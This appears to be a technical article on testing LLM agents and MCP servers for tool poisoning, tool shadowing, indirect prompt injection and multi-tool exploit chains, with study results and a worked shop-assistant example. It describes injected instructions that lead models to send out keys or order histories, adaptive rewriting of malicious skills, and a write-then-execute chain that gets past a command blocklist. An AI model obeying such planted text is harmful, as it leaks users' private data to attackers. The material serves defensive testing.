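The monitor wasn't better than every defence that relied on a model. Marking untrusted text and adding an LLM to detect attacks reduced obedience to 12% on the smaller model and to zero on the larger, though the attacks in this test didn't adapt to the defences. The prompt-based defences failed completely in a simulation with persistent attackers, but Aljumaily and colleagues had assumed that such defences weaken with each attempt. Their own results for the larger model contradict that assumption.

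Stricter monitors also blocked more attacks. Of 33 attack variants that worked without a defence, a simple check of the arguments let through 18, a more careful check let through 6, and the strictest monitor let through 1.

If the direct call opens the planted file but the assistant refuses in every trial, the shop's record for read_attachment should show "flaw confirmed" for the direct call and "not reached" for the model, along with the model's version and the number of trials. The flaw remains open until the tool itself rejects the path.

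### Attacks on the scanner's own model

A scanner that uses an LLM to plan its tests has the same weakness as the applications it tests. PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or product review that the scanner will read. The scanner may follow them and delete a user, or read an internal page and post its contents publicly. Such a scanner can be a valuable target because it is often logged in and runs inside the company's network.

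*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for 14 variants of prompt injection against AI security agents, including attacks in which the tested server takes control of the tester's machine. A four-layer defence stopped all of them. But the same researchers designed the defence and chose the attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would stop others.

An attacker can also mislead the scanner into missing a flaw. *PhantomSkill* (2026) describes two ways to do this when an LLM reviews code. The attacker can add code that draws the model's attention away from the real flaw, or disguise a deliberate attack as an ordinary programming mistake so that the model treats it as less serious.

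VIPER-MCP has some protection against misleading server replies because its hooks record what reaches the sinks. However, the LLMs that score the prompts and judge the outcome still read those replies. The hooks also run inside the server's process, where malicious code could interfere with them, so they suit servers that are flawed but not malicious. For an unfamiliar server, the tester would do better to rely on evidence from outside the process, such as the sandbox's log of files and connections.

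PortSwigger recommends giving the scanner a dedicated test account with only the permissions the test needs, and enforcing those limits on the server instead of relying on the scanner's model to refuse. For the shop, that means a customer account with invented orders and no access to the company's internal systems. If a hostile review takes over the scanner, it can spoil the scan but can't reach real customers' data.

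## How can a tool's description or output attack the model, and how is that tested?

A hostile review that takes over an LLM-based scanner could also take over the shop's assistant. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the assistant calls fetch_page with the address of a tracking page. The page's owner has added an instruction to email the customer's order history to an outside address. If the model follows it, it calls search_orders and then send_email. None of the tools has a bug and every argument is valid, so a scan of the tools' code would find nothing wrong.

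The attack works because the model reads instructions and data in the same context. Hostile text can get there in three ways:

| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | whoever controls a tool's server or package, in the tool's description | as soon as the application connects to the server |
| Tool shadowing | the same, but the text changes how the model uses somebody else's tool | as soon as the application connects to the server |
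| Indirect injection through output | anyone who can write a web page, comment or file that an honest tool returns | after the tool has run |

### Poisoned descriptions

In *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) built a tool that adds two numbers and takes a text argument called "sidenote". Its description contained an instruction to read the user's private login key and put it in that argument. When the user asked for a sum, the model called the host's own file-reading tool, then sent the key to the attacker's server along with the two numbers.

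In another version of the attack, the description was innocent, but the tool failed on purpose and returned an error message about a missing argument. Li and Gao tried both versions on four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) with up to three models each. That gave ten combinations, with five trials of each attack. The average success rates were:

| What the attack misused | Through the description | Through the error message |
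|---|---|---|
| The host's built-in tools, such as file reading | 84% | 96% |
| The conversation and other text sent to the model | 82% | 94% |
| Tools provided by MCP servers | 60% | 74% |

The error message worked better in all three cases. It is also harder to notice, because the hosts don't display it and a scanner that reads only descriptions never receives it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes flagged the instruction as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but followed it anyway, so testers should judge the model by its tool calls, not by whether it expresses suspicion.

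An attack's success also depends on the host. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a tool with a poisoned description 15 times on each of ten combinations of host and model, and the attack succeeded in 89% of trials on average. With GPT-4o, it succeeded every time in fast-agent, an open-source framework, but never in Cursor. When the researchers added Cursor's standing instructions for its models to fast-agent, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. These instructions seem to stop only some attacks, because one of Li and Gao's poisoned descriptions worked on GPT-4o in Cursor in 80% of trials.

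### Tool shadowing

Li and Gao also gave their adding tool a description with a false rule about where emails should go. When the user asked for an email to a colleague, the model called the legitimate send_email tool on another server but filled in the attacker's address, even though the adding tool never ran. The attack worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. All the hosts except Cline show only a short summary by default, so the user sees that an email was sent but not the recipient's address. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway.

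The shop could suffer the same attack if its developers installed a third-party plugin, such as a currency converter. A log of tool names would look normal, since the model called send_email when the customer wanted an email. Only a log that includes the arguments would reveal the wrong recipient.

Some scanners use "shadowing" for a different problem, in which two servers offer tools with the same name. A test for one problem won't detect the other. Li and Gao call the same-name problem "tool confusion" and found it in Cursor. Cursor adds the server's name to each tool in the list it shows the model but ignores that name when it calls the tool. It always ran whichever of the two came first in the list, even if the model had chosen the other.

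### How often models obey

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of poisoned descriptions. It has 1,348 test cases, written with the help of LLMs, for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case combines an ordinary request with one extra tool whose description is poisoned. The attack succeeds only if the model tries to carry out the malicious action with one of the server's legitimate tools, so the poisoned tool needs no permissions of its own.

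Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for what the poisoned tool offered, and 26.7% when the poisoned tool was disguised as a background check.

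The models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was under 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counts this as a failed attack because it isn't stealthy, but a real user would still be running the attacker's code.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, which supports this conclusion. The effect of size is less clear, since with reasoning on, the 14b version had a lower rate than the smaller 8b version (27.1% against 41.8%).

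All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe the assistants people use now. The best evidence on newer models comes from VeriGrey, which adapts its attacks to the model under test.

### Hostile text from an honest tool

To poison a tool's description, an attacker has to control a server or persuade somebody to install a package, but to get hostile text into a tool's output, they may only need to post a comment. In *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack*, Manic (2026) warns of this danger for WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools to visiting AI agents. Even if the site's owner is honest, a tool that returns user comments can return instructions that an agent can't distinguish from the owner's text.

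For the shop, which wrote all four of its tools, this is the more likely attack. A tester can begin by asking who can write text that ends up in each tool's output. Web pages and uploaded files are the obvious sources. The results of search_orders come from the shop's own database, but they may include delivery notes that customers typed.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a tool with hostile output, and the attack succeeded in every trial on all ten combinations. None of the hosts filtered the output before adding it to the model's context. The tool in this test was malicious, but the same text from a benign tool would enter the context the same way.

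Attack text that works in an output may fail in a description. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks from InjecAgent, a test set for hostile outputs, into tool descriptions, the success rate on Qwen3-8b was at most 0.1%. They suggest that an output has more influence because it is the newest text when the model decides what to do next. A description is one of many that the model read earlier, so it needs to specify when the model should act and give a plausible reason. A scanner that uses the same attack text for outputs and descriptions would probably make descriptions look safer than they are.

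### Scanners that read descriptions

The easiest test is to check tool descriptions before connecting the tools to a model. Two well-known scanners that do this are agent-scan and Cisco's MCP Scanner. Invariant Labs developed agent-scan as mcp-scan, and the security company Snyk now maintains it. Cisco's scanner requests a server's list of tools and compares their descriptions and argument schemas with text patterns typical of attacks. It can also use an LLM to judge them.

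Patterns catch suspicious wording, but honest developers often use the same words. For example, the shop might sensibly include "You must call this tool before send_email" in its description of search_orders, but one of Cisco's patterns would probably flag it. An attacker could avoid "must" and phrase a harmful rule as a polite suggestion.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's patterns, without the LLM judge, on 1,907 recorded agent sessions. The patterns flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of those without, so they did about as well as chance. Some of the tampered servers had changes only in their code, which a scanner can't detect by reading descriptions.

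An LLM judge can recognise unusual phrasing, but it has to guess from the description what the code does. Sun and colleagues found that Cisco's judge labelled tools unsafe because they were powerful, even when their code was sound. It would be better for a judge or human reviewer to check whether the description asks for something the tool doesn't need. For example, a currency converter's description doesn't need to mention email recipients or ask for the customer's order history.

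In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested how well scanners detect malicious servers. They wrote a program that assembles servers from a stock of malicious and harmless parts, and used it to produce 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. They then ran two scanners on these: mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that uses an LLM agent to read source code and settings.

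mcp-scan detected 4 of the 120 servers, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. The total makes it look worse than it is, because most of the servers had their malicious content in places that mcp-scan largely ignores, such as startup code. But poisoned descriptions are its main target, and it still missed most of the ten servers in that group.

AI-Infra-Guard did much better on malicious code than on misleading text:

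| Where the attack was | Detected by AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|
| Startup code | 10 of 10 |
| Launch settings | 8 of 10 |
| Tool code | 7 of 10 |
| Tool description | 4 of 10 |
| Tool output | 2 of 10 |

Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, and the results could vary between runs. The drawback of mcp-scan is that it has to start a local server, and so run its startup code, to get the descriptions. The test included no harmless servers, so it does not show how often the scanners raise false alarms. Many of the 120 servers also shared parts, since the program had only ten malicious tools to choose from. Missing one of those tools could count as a miss on several servers.

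### Planting a harmless instruction

Testers can't tell from a tool's description what a web page will contain next week or whether a particular model would follow instructions on that page. To test the model, they plant a harmless instruction and watch which tools the model calls.

For the shop, the tester creates a parcel-tracking page with normal delivery details and a request to email a summary to a test address, with a unique code in the subject line. With the test mail server in place, the tester poses as a customer and asks where the parcel is. The log of tool calls then shows how far the attack got:

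| What happened | What to record |
|---|---|
| fetch_page never ran | not reached |
| fetch_page ran, and the model made only the calls the customer's request needed | instruction ignored in this trial |
| the model called send_email with the test address, but the application blocked the call | model obeyed, application stopped it |
| the test mail server received a message with the code | attack succeeded |

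The tester also needs a control page without the instruction, in case the assistant normally sends an email after answering a question about a parcel. The tester can tell which text the model followed by putting a different code in each place, such as the web page, an uploaded file, and the description of an extra tool on a test server. In any test through a model, one trial proves little, and so do repeated trials with the same wording.

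### VeriGrey's use of tool calls as feedback

Modern models recognise many simple planted instructions, so a test with fixed wording may find nothing. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built *VeriGrey*, a fuzzer that revises the planted instruction after each attempt. It records each tool call with its arguments, and keeps an instruction if it leads to a new sequence of calls. Ordinary fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program run new code, but this is a poor guide for agents because an agent runs much the same code whether it reads a harmless file or a secret one.

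VeriGrey adds successful instructions to its results. It gives each unsuccessful instruction it keeps one point each for a new tool, a new step from one tool to another and a new sequence of tool calls, and the total determines how many variations it tries next. Suppose the first planted page leads the shop's assistant to call only fetch_page, and a revised page leads it to call fetch_page and then search_orders. The customer's data hasn't left the shop, but the revised page earns all three points and gets three variations, one of which may lead the assistant to call send_email.

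An LLM writes the variations from the failed instruction, the resulting tool calls and a guess at the user's request. It tries to make the planted task look like a necessary part of that request, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. In the shop example, the page would present the email as a step in tracking the parcel.

The researchers tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with 97 user tasks, such as managing a calendar or paying a bill. Each user task came with about nine malicious tasks on average, and VeriGrey could run the agent up to 100 times to try to get all of them done. For comparison, they wrote a simpler fuzzer that ignores tool calls and rewrites instructions without linking them to the user's request.

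| Model | Malicious tasks achieved by the simpler fuzzer | Malicious tasks achieved by VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

A malicious task counts as a success if it worked at least once, so 70.7% isn't the chance that a single planted instruction works. The table is also a poor ranking of the models' resistance, because the same model wrote the attacks and ran the agent. Gemini's lower figure could mean it resists attacks better or writes weaker ones.

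With GPT-4.1, removing the feedback from tool calls reduced VeriGrey's success rate from 70.7% to 59.6%, and removing context bridging reduced it to 44.0%. Context bridging had a larger effect overall, but the feedback was especially useful for the hardest tasks, where removing it halved the rate from 43.3% to 21.6%. Those tasks often need several tool calls, and the feedback rewards partial progress.

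Zhang and colleagues then tried four defences on about a third of the user tasks, again with GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Malicious tasks achieved by VeriGrey | User's tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Marking tool outputs as data | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| A classifier that detects injections and stops the agent | 21.6% | 50.4% |
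| A list of permitted tools, chosen before the agent starts | 17.4% | 81.7% |

Repeating the user's request looked much more effective against the simpler fuzzer, whose success rate fell from 41.2% to 17.4%. A team that tested this defence only with weak attacks would have overrated it. The classifier stopped many attacks but also interrupted a lot of legitimate work.

The list of permitted tools gave the best balance. If a customer asks only where a parcel is, the shop's list would contain search_orders and fetch_page, so a hostile page couldn't make the model send an email. This doesn't help when the customer asks for the answer by email, because send_email then has to be on the list.

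VeriGrey also worked on agents that people use. On Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, it achieved nine of ten malicious tasks, while the simpler fuzzer achieved six. The tests on OpenClaw, a personal assistant, used newer models. Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which combine a script with written instructions and are available from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Zhang and colleagues took ten skills with malicious instructions from ClawHub and tried them unchanged. They then used VeriGrey to rewrite the instructions, with up to 20 runs for each skill.

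| Model | Original skills that worked | Skills that worked after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The models resisted nearly all the human-written attacks but few of the adapted ones. Ten skills are a small sample, and companies have released newer models since. Still, the gap is large enough that a low score on a fixed set of attacks, such as MCPTox, would be weak evidence that a new model is safe.

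### How common are poisoned descriptions?

Researchers disagree about how many public servers have poisoned descriptions, partly because they count different things. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study by Hasan and colleagues (2025) that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Padilla's scanner flagged a larger share of live servers.

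Researchers who read the flagged descriptions by hand have found far fewer real attacks. Lusk (2026), in *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It*, scanned 1,139 servers, and two rules for hidden instructions flagged seven. None was a real attack. Two were security tools that contained typical attack phrases because they search for them, and another was a deliberate test case. Lusk explains only five of the seven, but even if the other two were real attacks, the rate would be about 0.2%.

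In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran Cisco's patterns on 33 servers with 433 tools and reviewed all 27 resulting flags. Eight were for prompt injection, but the flagged descriptions contained ordinary advice about using the server's tools, such as which one to call first. Another was for script injection, in a description that said the tool removes scripts. Cankurt considers six of the flags genuine concerns, but they involve powerful abilities, such as searching a disk or running any SQL command, not hidden instructions.

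For *MalTool* (2026), two researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 real tools that a combination of scanners had flagged. They found no explicit malicious behaviour.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | servers classed as having tool poisoning | 5.5%, in a study of 1,899 servers |
| Padilla | live servers flagged for tool poisoning | 47 of 414 |
| Lusk | flagged servers confirmed by hand | 0 of 7, from 1,139 servers |
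| Cankurt | "prompt injection" flags confirmed by hand | 0 of 8, from 33 servers |
| *MalTool* | flagged tools found to be malicious by hand | 0 of 200 |

The manual reviews have a weakness too, because nobody read the descriptions that the scanners passed. Lusk also adjusted the rules to reduce false alarms before the full scan, so the rules may have missed some real attacks. But missed attacks probably don't explain the whole difference. If 5.5% of Lusk's servers had been poisoned, there would have been about 63 of them. Even a scanner that caught only 16%, the rate for Cisco's patterns in the test on agent sessions, should have found about ten.

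The true rate among public open-source MCP servers is therefore probably well below 5.5%, at least for descriptions with deliberately harmful instructions. Private servers and other marketplaces may differ. On ClawHub, Zhang and colleagues found 74 skills that security scanners had flagged as malicious or as possible prompt injection, and chose their ten test cases from these.

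## How are flaws that need several tools found?

The hostile tracking page could steal a customer's order history only by combining fetch_page, search_orders and send_email. A scanner that tests each tool separately might find no flaw in any of them.

In a direct dependency, one tool's output becomes another tool's argument, as when search_orders returns a tracking link that the model passes to fetch_page. In an indirect dependency, one call stores something, such as a file or a database record, that a later call uses. The terms come from *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fuzzer for chains of tools.

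*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with an indirect dependency between two tools. The execute_command tool refuses certain commands, such as the one that deletes files, and the write_file tool saves text to disk. An attacker can use write_file to save a forbidden command in a script, then run the script with execute_command. The forbidden command runs because execute_command checks only the command it receives, not the contents of the script. A test of execute_command alone would show it refusing forbidden commands, as intended.

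### From read_attachment to send_email

Suppose a customer whose parcel arrived damaged uploads the receipt and asks the assistant to email the purchase date to the courier's claims desk. The assistant calls read_attachment, which opens the customer's own file in the permitted folder and returns the whole receipt. It then calls send_email with the email address the customer gave, but copies the whole receipt into the message, including the customer's home address and card number.

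Both tools did their jobs, and there was no attacker. The flaw is that the courier received more than the customer meant to share. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure and define it with sets:

*D*_over = (*D*_sent − (*D*_asked ∪ *D*_needed)) ∩ *D*_source

*D*_source is everything the first tool returned, and *D*_sent is the part of it that reached the outsider. *D*_asked is what the user asked to send, and *D*_needed is anything else the task requires. Here the assistant sent the date, order number, home address and card number. The customer had asked it to send the date, and the courier needs the order number to find the parcel. The home address and card number were neither asked for nor needed, so they are over-exposed.

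To test for this, the shop could upload a receipt with an invented card number and look for that number on the test mail server. The hard part is deciding which data the task needs. AgentRaft has three LLMs vote on this, and in a hand-labelled sample, 97.5% of the fields they flagged were actually over-exposed.

Lin and colleagues ran AgentRaft on five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and found over-exposure in 759 of 2,337 tool chains (32%). They counted a chain if any of five prompts caused a leak. Of the individual prompts that triggered the intended chain, 26% caused a leak. All five agents used the same model, yet this rate ranged from 12% for Claude Code to 34% for Codex, so the software around the model matters too. The researchers put sensitive fields in the test files, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users leak data.

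### How ChainFuzzer finds and confirms chains

ChainFuzzer, published in March 2026, starts at the end of a tool chain, where the harm would occur. It searches each tool's code for sinks, which are operations that run commands or code, send web requests, query databases or fill in templates. It keeps only the tools with an argument that can reach a sink. VIPER-MCP also traces arguments to sinks, but aims each prompt at a single tool.

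ChainFuzzer then works backwards, linking an earlier tool to a later one if a returned field fits the later tool's argument, or if the earlier tool stores something the later one can read. This produces many chains that no user would want, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index, so an LLM removes the implausible ones.

For each remaining chain, an LLM writes a prompt that should make the agent call the tools in order. ChainFuzzer runs the agent, compares its calls with the intended chain and repairs the part of the prompt for the step where they diverged. For example, if a later tool needs a file that doesn't exist yet, the new prompt includes a step that creates it. ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row.

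ChainFuzzer adds a hostile value only after that, either in the user's message or in outside content that a tool reads. If the model refuses or alters the value, ChainFuzzer tries other forms of it. An oracle for each type of sink checks whether the attack worked.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Tools | 998 |
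| Tools with a reachable sink | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a stable prompt | 2,213 |
| Confirmed flaws | 365 |
| Confirmed flaws that needed several tools | 302 |

The flaws were in 19 of the 20 applications. On average, an application took 3.4 hours and about 6 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

Removing any of the main parts greatly reduced the number of confirmed flaws:

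| Version of ChainFuzzer | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Complete | 365 |
| No new forms of refused values | 132 |
| No prompt repair | 96 |
| No chain extraction | 63 |

In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the chain in 27% of runs with the original prompts and in 95% with the repaired prompts. The 175 chains without a stable prompt belong in the "not reached" column.

Wu and colleagues conclude that testing single tools would miss most of the flaws, since 302 of 365 needed several tools. That is true of tests that go through the model, but calling each tool directly might find more of them. A tool with a reachable sink has, by definition, an argument that leads to the sink, so sending a hostile value straight to that tool might expose many of the same weaknesses. The researchers don't report trying this.

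The 365 flaws end in at most 199 tools, so one repair may fix several of them. Some of the flaws may be intended behaviour, because the oracle for command injection requires only that the hostile value influence a command the tool runs. A tool meant to run any command its user types would also meet that requirement.

### SCAN-MCP's reports and confirmed flaws

Zha and colleagues did test the final tool alone. Their system, SCAN-MCP (November 2026), looks for chains within a single MCP server. It works mostly from source code, and human analysts run a sample of the attacks it proposes.

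SCAN-MCP finds the function behind each tool and extracts a code slice containing that function and the other functions in the repository that it calls. An LLM reads the slice and lists where outside data can enter and which dangerous operations it contains. For every ordered pair of tools, the LLM judges whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition that the second needs. The results form a graph, with tools as points and dependencies as arrows.

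Ordinary code then searches the graph for chains of up to four tools. A chain must begin with untrusted input, end in a dangerous operation and pass data between tools at least once. For each candidate, the LLM writes a sequence of calls and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. SCAN-MCP counts the candidate as a reported finding before anyone has run the calls. It counts the finding as confirmed only after an analyst runs them in an isolated virtual machine and sees the predicted effect.

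The researchers applied SCAN-MCP to 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, but had analysts check the findings on only 100 of those servers:

| | One tool | Several tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported on all 10,121 servers | 18,701 | 8,422 | 27,123 |
| Reported on the 100 sampled servers | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Confirmed on the 100 sampled servers | 105 | 19 | 124 |

Precision on the sample was therefore 83% overall and 95% for chains. For each of the 19 confirmed chains, the researchers also tried to produce the same effect with the final tool alone, from the same state and with the same privileges, and never succeeded. This is better evidence that some flaws need several tools than ChainFuzzer's count is, though the 19 chains came from only nine servers.

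The 95% precision found in the sample can't reliably be applied to all 8,422 reported chains. It rests on 19 successes out of 20, so the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%, even if the chains were independent. The sample also had no chains from servers with 50 or more tools, which account for 31% of the reported chains in the full collection. Some of the 8,422 are also near-duplicates, and grouping similar reports leaves 6,848.

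In one confirmed chain, an agent using a browser-automation server opened an attacker's website, clicked its file-selection button and uploaded a private file from the user's computer. The vendor initially considered the problem out of scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the upload tool handles file paths.

### Growth in the number of combinations

The shop's 32 test points included the *n*(*n* − 1) = 12 ordered pairs of tools but no longer chains. With *n* tools, there are also *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ordered triples:

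| Tools | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 |

Testing each of the 6,840 triples 20 times through a model would take 136,800 runs.

If only the order of the calls matters, a tester can cover many combinations in one run. NIST's guide *Testing Event Sequences* gives 22 orderings of 20 events that together contain every ordered triple. Covering every ordered pair takes only two sequences, a list of the events and the same list reversed. Such sequences could expose a tool that misbehaves whenever a particular other tool has run before it. But they don't ensure that data passes between the tools, since send_email can run after read_attachment without sending any of the attachment.

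### Ruling out combinations

Matching types is an old way to reduce the number of sequences. *REST-ler* (2018), a fuzzer for web APIs, adds a request to a sequence only if earlier responses supply the object types the request needs. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) criticised the simple rules in such tools as inaccurate because they miss some links and infer false ones.

Type matching is even weaker for LLM tools because so many of their arguments are strings. By type alone, the text of a receipt could be passed as a search query, a web address, a file path or the body of an email. AgentRaft therefore matches types first, then uses an LLM to judge whether each link makes sense. Its four test agents had 13,682 ordered pairs of tools in total, and human reviewers found a real data dependency in only 720, about 5%. AgentRaft found 653 of these. It missed the other 67 mostly because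 the dependency was implicit or the data had an unusual format.

Longer chains are more likely to contain a link that AgentRaft misses. If it has a 91% chance of finding each link, independently of the others, it has about a 75% chance of finding all three links in a chain of four tools.

SCAN-MCP shows that proposing links between tools can be cheap. Having an LLM judge all 462 ordered pairs on a server with 22 tools would cost about $0.19 at the measured rate. Running the resulting attacks takes more resources, and filters that reduce this work also discard real flaws. Without SCAN-MCP's filters, analysts confirmed 168 findings on the 100 servers instead of 124, including eight more chains, but had to check 519 reports instead of 150.

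Permission labels reduce the number of chains in another way. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, label tools by whether they bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Stealing data requires all three abilities. The shop's labels might be:

| Tool | Brings in outside text | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_orders | yes, in delivery notes | yes | no |
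| fetch_page | yes | no | yes, inside a web address |
| read_attachment | yes | yes | no |
| send_email | no | no | yes |

Only 6 of the shop's 24 ordered triples have the three abilities in the right order. But a rule that requires three different tools would miss the chain from read_attachment to send_email, because read_attachment can supply both the hostile instruction and the private data. Four of the 12 ordered pairs are dangerous in this way.

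Labels also help find only the kind of harm they were designed for. A rule for data theft would miss a hostile page that makes the assistant send spam from the shop's address, because no private data is involved. Labels can also be wrong. Annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could supply some labels automatically, but the protocol requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

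AgentRaft and SCAN-MCP both exclude chains that use the same tool twice. That would leave out an attack in which fetch_page reads a hostile page, search_orders gets a customer's home address, and fetch_page then sends that address out in a URL.

Another kind of chain is hard to represent in a graph of pairs. Suppose refund_order needs an order number from search_orders and a bank account number from read_attachment. Neither search_orders nor read_attachment can trigger a refund alone, and neither passes data to the other, so no single path contains both. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but reach a forbidden result together, and that a graph of pairs can't express this without extra points for the combinations.

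### Tools from different owners

The maker of a currency-converter plugin can test its own tool but cannot know that the shop also uses search_orders and send_email. This separation is deliberate in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host.

The model reads text from all the MCP servers together. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) points out that the MCP specification sets no isolation boundaries between servers, so one server's output can influence calls to another. But complete isolation would block legitimate work, such as reading a configuration file through one server and then querying a database through another.

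Zhao, Hou and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers. Judging by the tools' descriptions, they flagged 5,666 as having at least one of the three abilities, and they confirmed 1,062 of these by running them. Of the confirmed tools, 1,043 had only one ability, so an attacker would usually have to combine several tools, which may well belong to different owners.

Snyk describes an example in the code editor Cursor that involved three tools. The first brought in an attacker's text through tickets from Jira, a system for tracking work. The second could read credentials from the user's files, and the third could send them out in a web request. The danger would be the same if GitHub replaced Jira or a database replaced the files, so blocking one known combination isn't enough.

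Only the host's operator can test such combinations, but they may not have every server's source code. SCAN-MCP needs that code and doesn't look for chains across servers. ChainFuzzer uses the code to find sinks. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) presents a method that examines the servers connected to an agent together. It builds a graph of possible tool sequences, labels the tools by trust, data sensitivity and ability to send data out, and scores the dangerous sequences. Someone still has to run a high-scoring sequence, because the score doesn't show whether a particular model would follow it.

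The shop could do this by connecting test copies of all its servers to one assistant. It could reuse its planted instructions and fake secrets, with a different secret in each private source. If a secret turns up in an outgoing email or web request, it identifies the source of the leak, and the log of tool calls shows the route. This works even if one of the servers belongs to a company that won't share its code.

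## How much do scans reach, and how far can their findings be trusted?

To judge a scan of its assistant, the shop needs to know how much the scan tested and how often its alerts are real.

### Choosing the denominator

Coverage is a fraction, so it can look high or low depending on the denominator. Suppose a scan of the shop's MCP server calls all four tools directly, sending nothing through the model, and tries a hostile value in one argument of each. Suppose these calls reach three of the eight sinks in the tools' code.

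| Denominator | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Tools | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Arguments | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Sinks | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Arguments on both routes | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| All test points | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 0 of 12 | 0% |

A report of "100% coverage" would be true of the tools, even though nobody had tested whether a customer could attack any of them through the assistant.

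Surveys have the same problem. Padilla tested 414 of the 640 public servers that Petrel confirmed, or 65%. The figure is about 2% when measured against the roughly 21,000 endpoints that Censys detected. Neither percentage shows how many of those servers' tools or arguments the scan tested.

### An example with 100 tools

A scanner can lose tools at every step between finding them and judging the result. Imagine a company with 100 tools:

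| Step | Tools left | Kept from the step before | Typical reason for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools exist | 100 | | |
| The scanner finds them | 90 | 90% | only staff accounts can see the tool |
| The tester can run them | 60 | 67% | the server won't start on the test machine |
| Calls get past login and format checks | 45 | 75% | the tester has no account with an outside service |
| The scanner has a suitable oracle | 30 | 67% | the scanner can't tell a wrong recipient from a right one |

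If the scan then finds no failures, the company may not realise that it tested only 30 of the 100 tools, or 30%. The scanner's own records would show 30 of 90, or 33%, because they omit the ten tools it never found. Someone summarising the results carelessly might write only that the scan found 90 tools and no flaws.

Testing a tool also doesn't guarantee finding its flaw. Suppose ten of the 100 tools are flawed, three of those are among the 30 tested, and the scanner detects 80% of the flaws in tools it tests. On average it finds 2.4 of the ten flawed tools, because its overall detection rate is its coverage times its detection rate on tested tools:

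0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

This assumes the flaws are spread evenly, which may be optimistic. Tools that need a login often handle private data, so the 70 untested tools could well matter more than the 30 tested ones.

### How many servers can a scanner run?

Real scans leave out even more. Ananto and colleagues started their test of ToFu, the fuzzer that checks tools against their descriptions, with a public dataset of MCP projects. After they removed duplicates, unpopular projects and projects in languages that ToFu doesn't support, 1,404 repositories with at least one tool remained.

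| Step | Repositories | Share of the 1,404 |
|---|---|---|
| Has at least one tool | 1,404 | 100% |
| Installs and lists its tools | 482 | 34% |
| Runs at least one tool call | 417 | 30% |
| Returns at least one success | 273 | 19% |

ToFu made no tool calls on two-thirds of the repositories because they either failed to build or didn't offer tools over standard input and output, the only transport the researchers used.

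The loss is greater when counted in tools than in repositories. The 1,404 repositories contained 24,194 tools, and the final 273 contained 3,405. A full run of ToFu executed only about 1,500 tools, which is 44% of those on the 273 servers and 6% of those in the 1,404 repositories.

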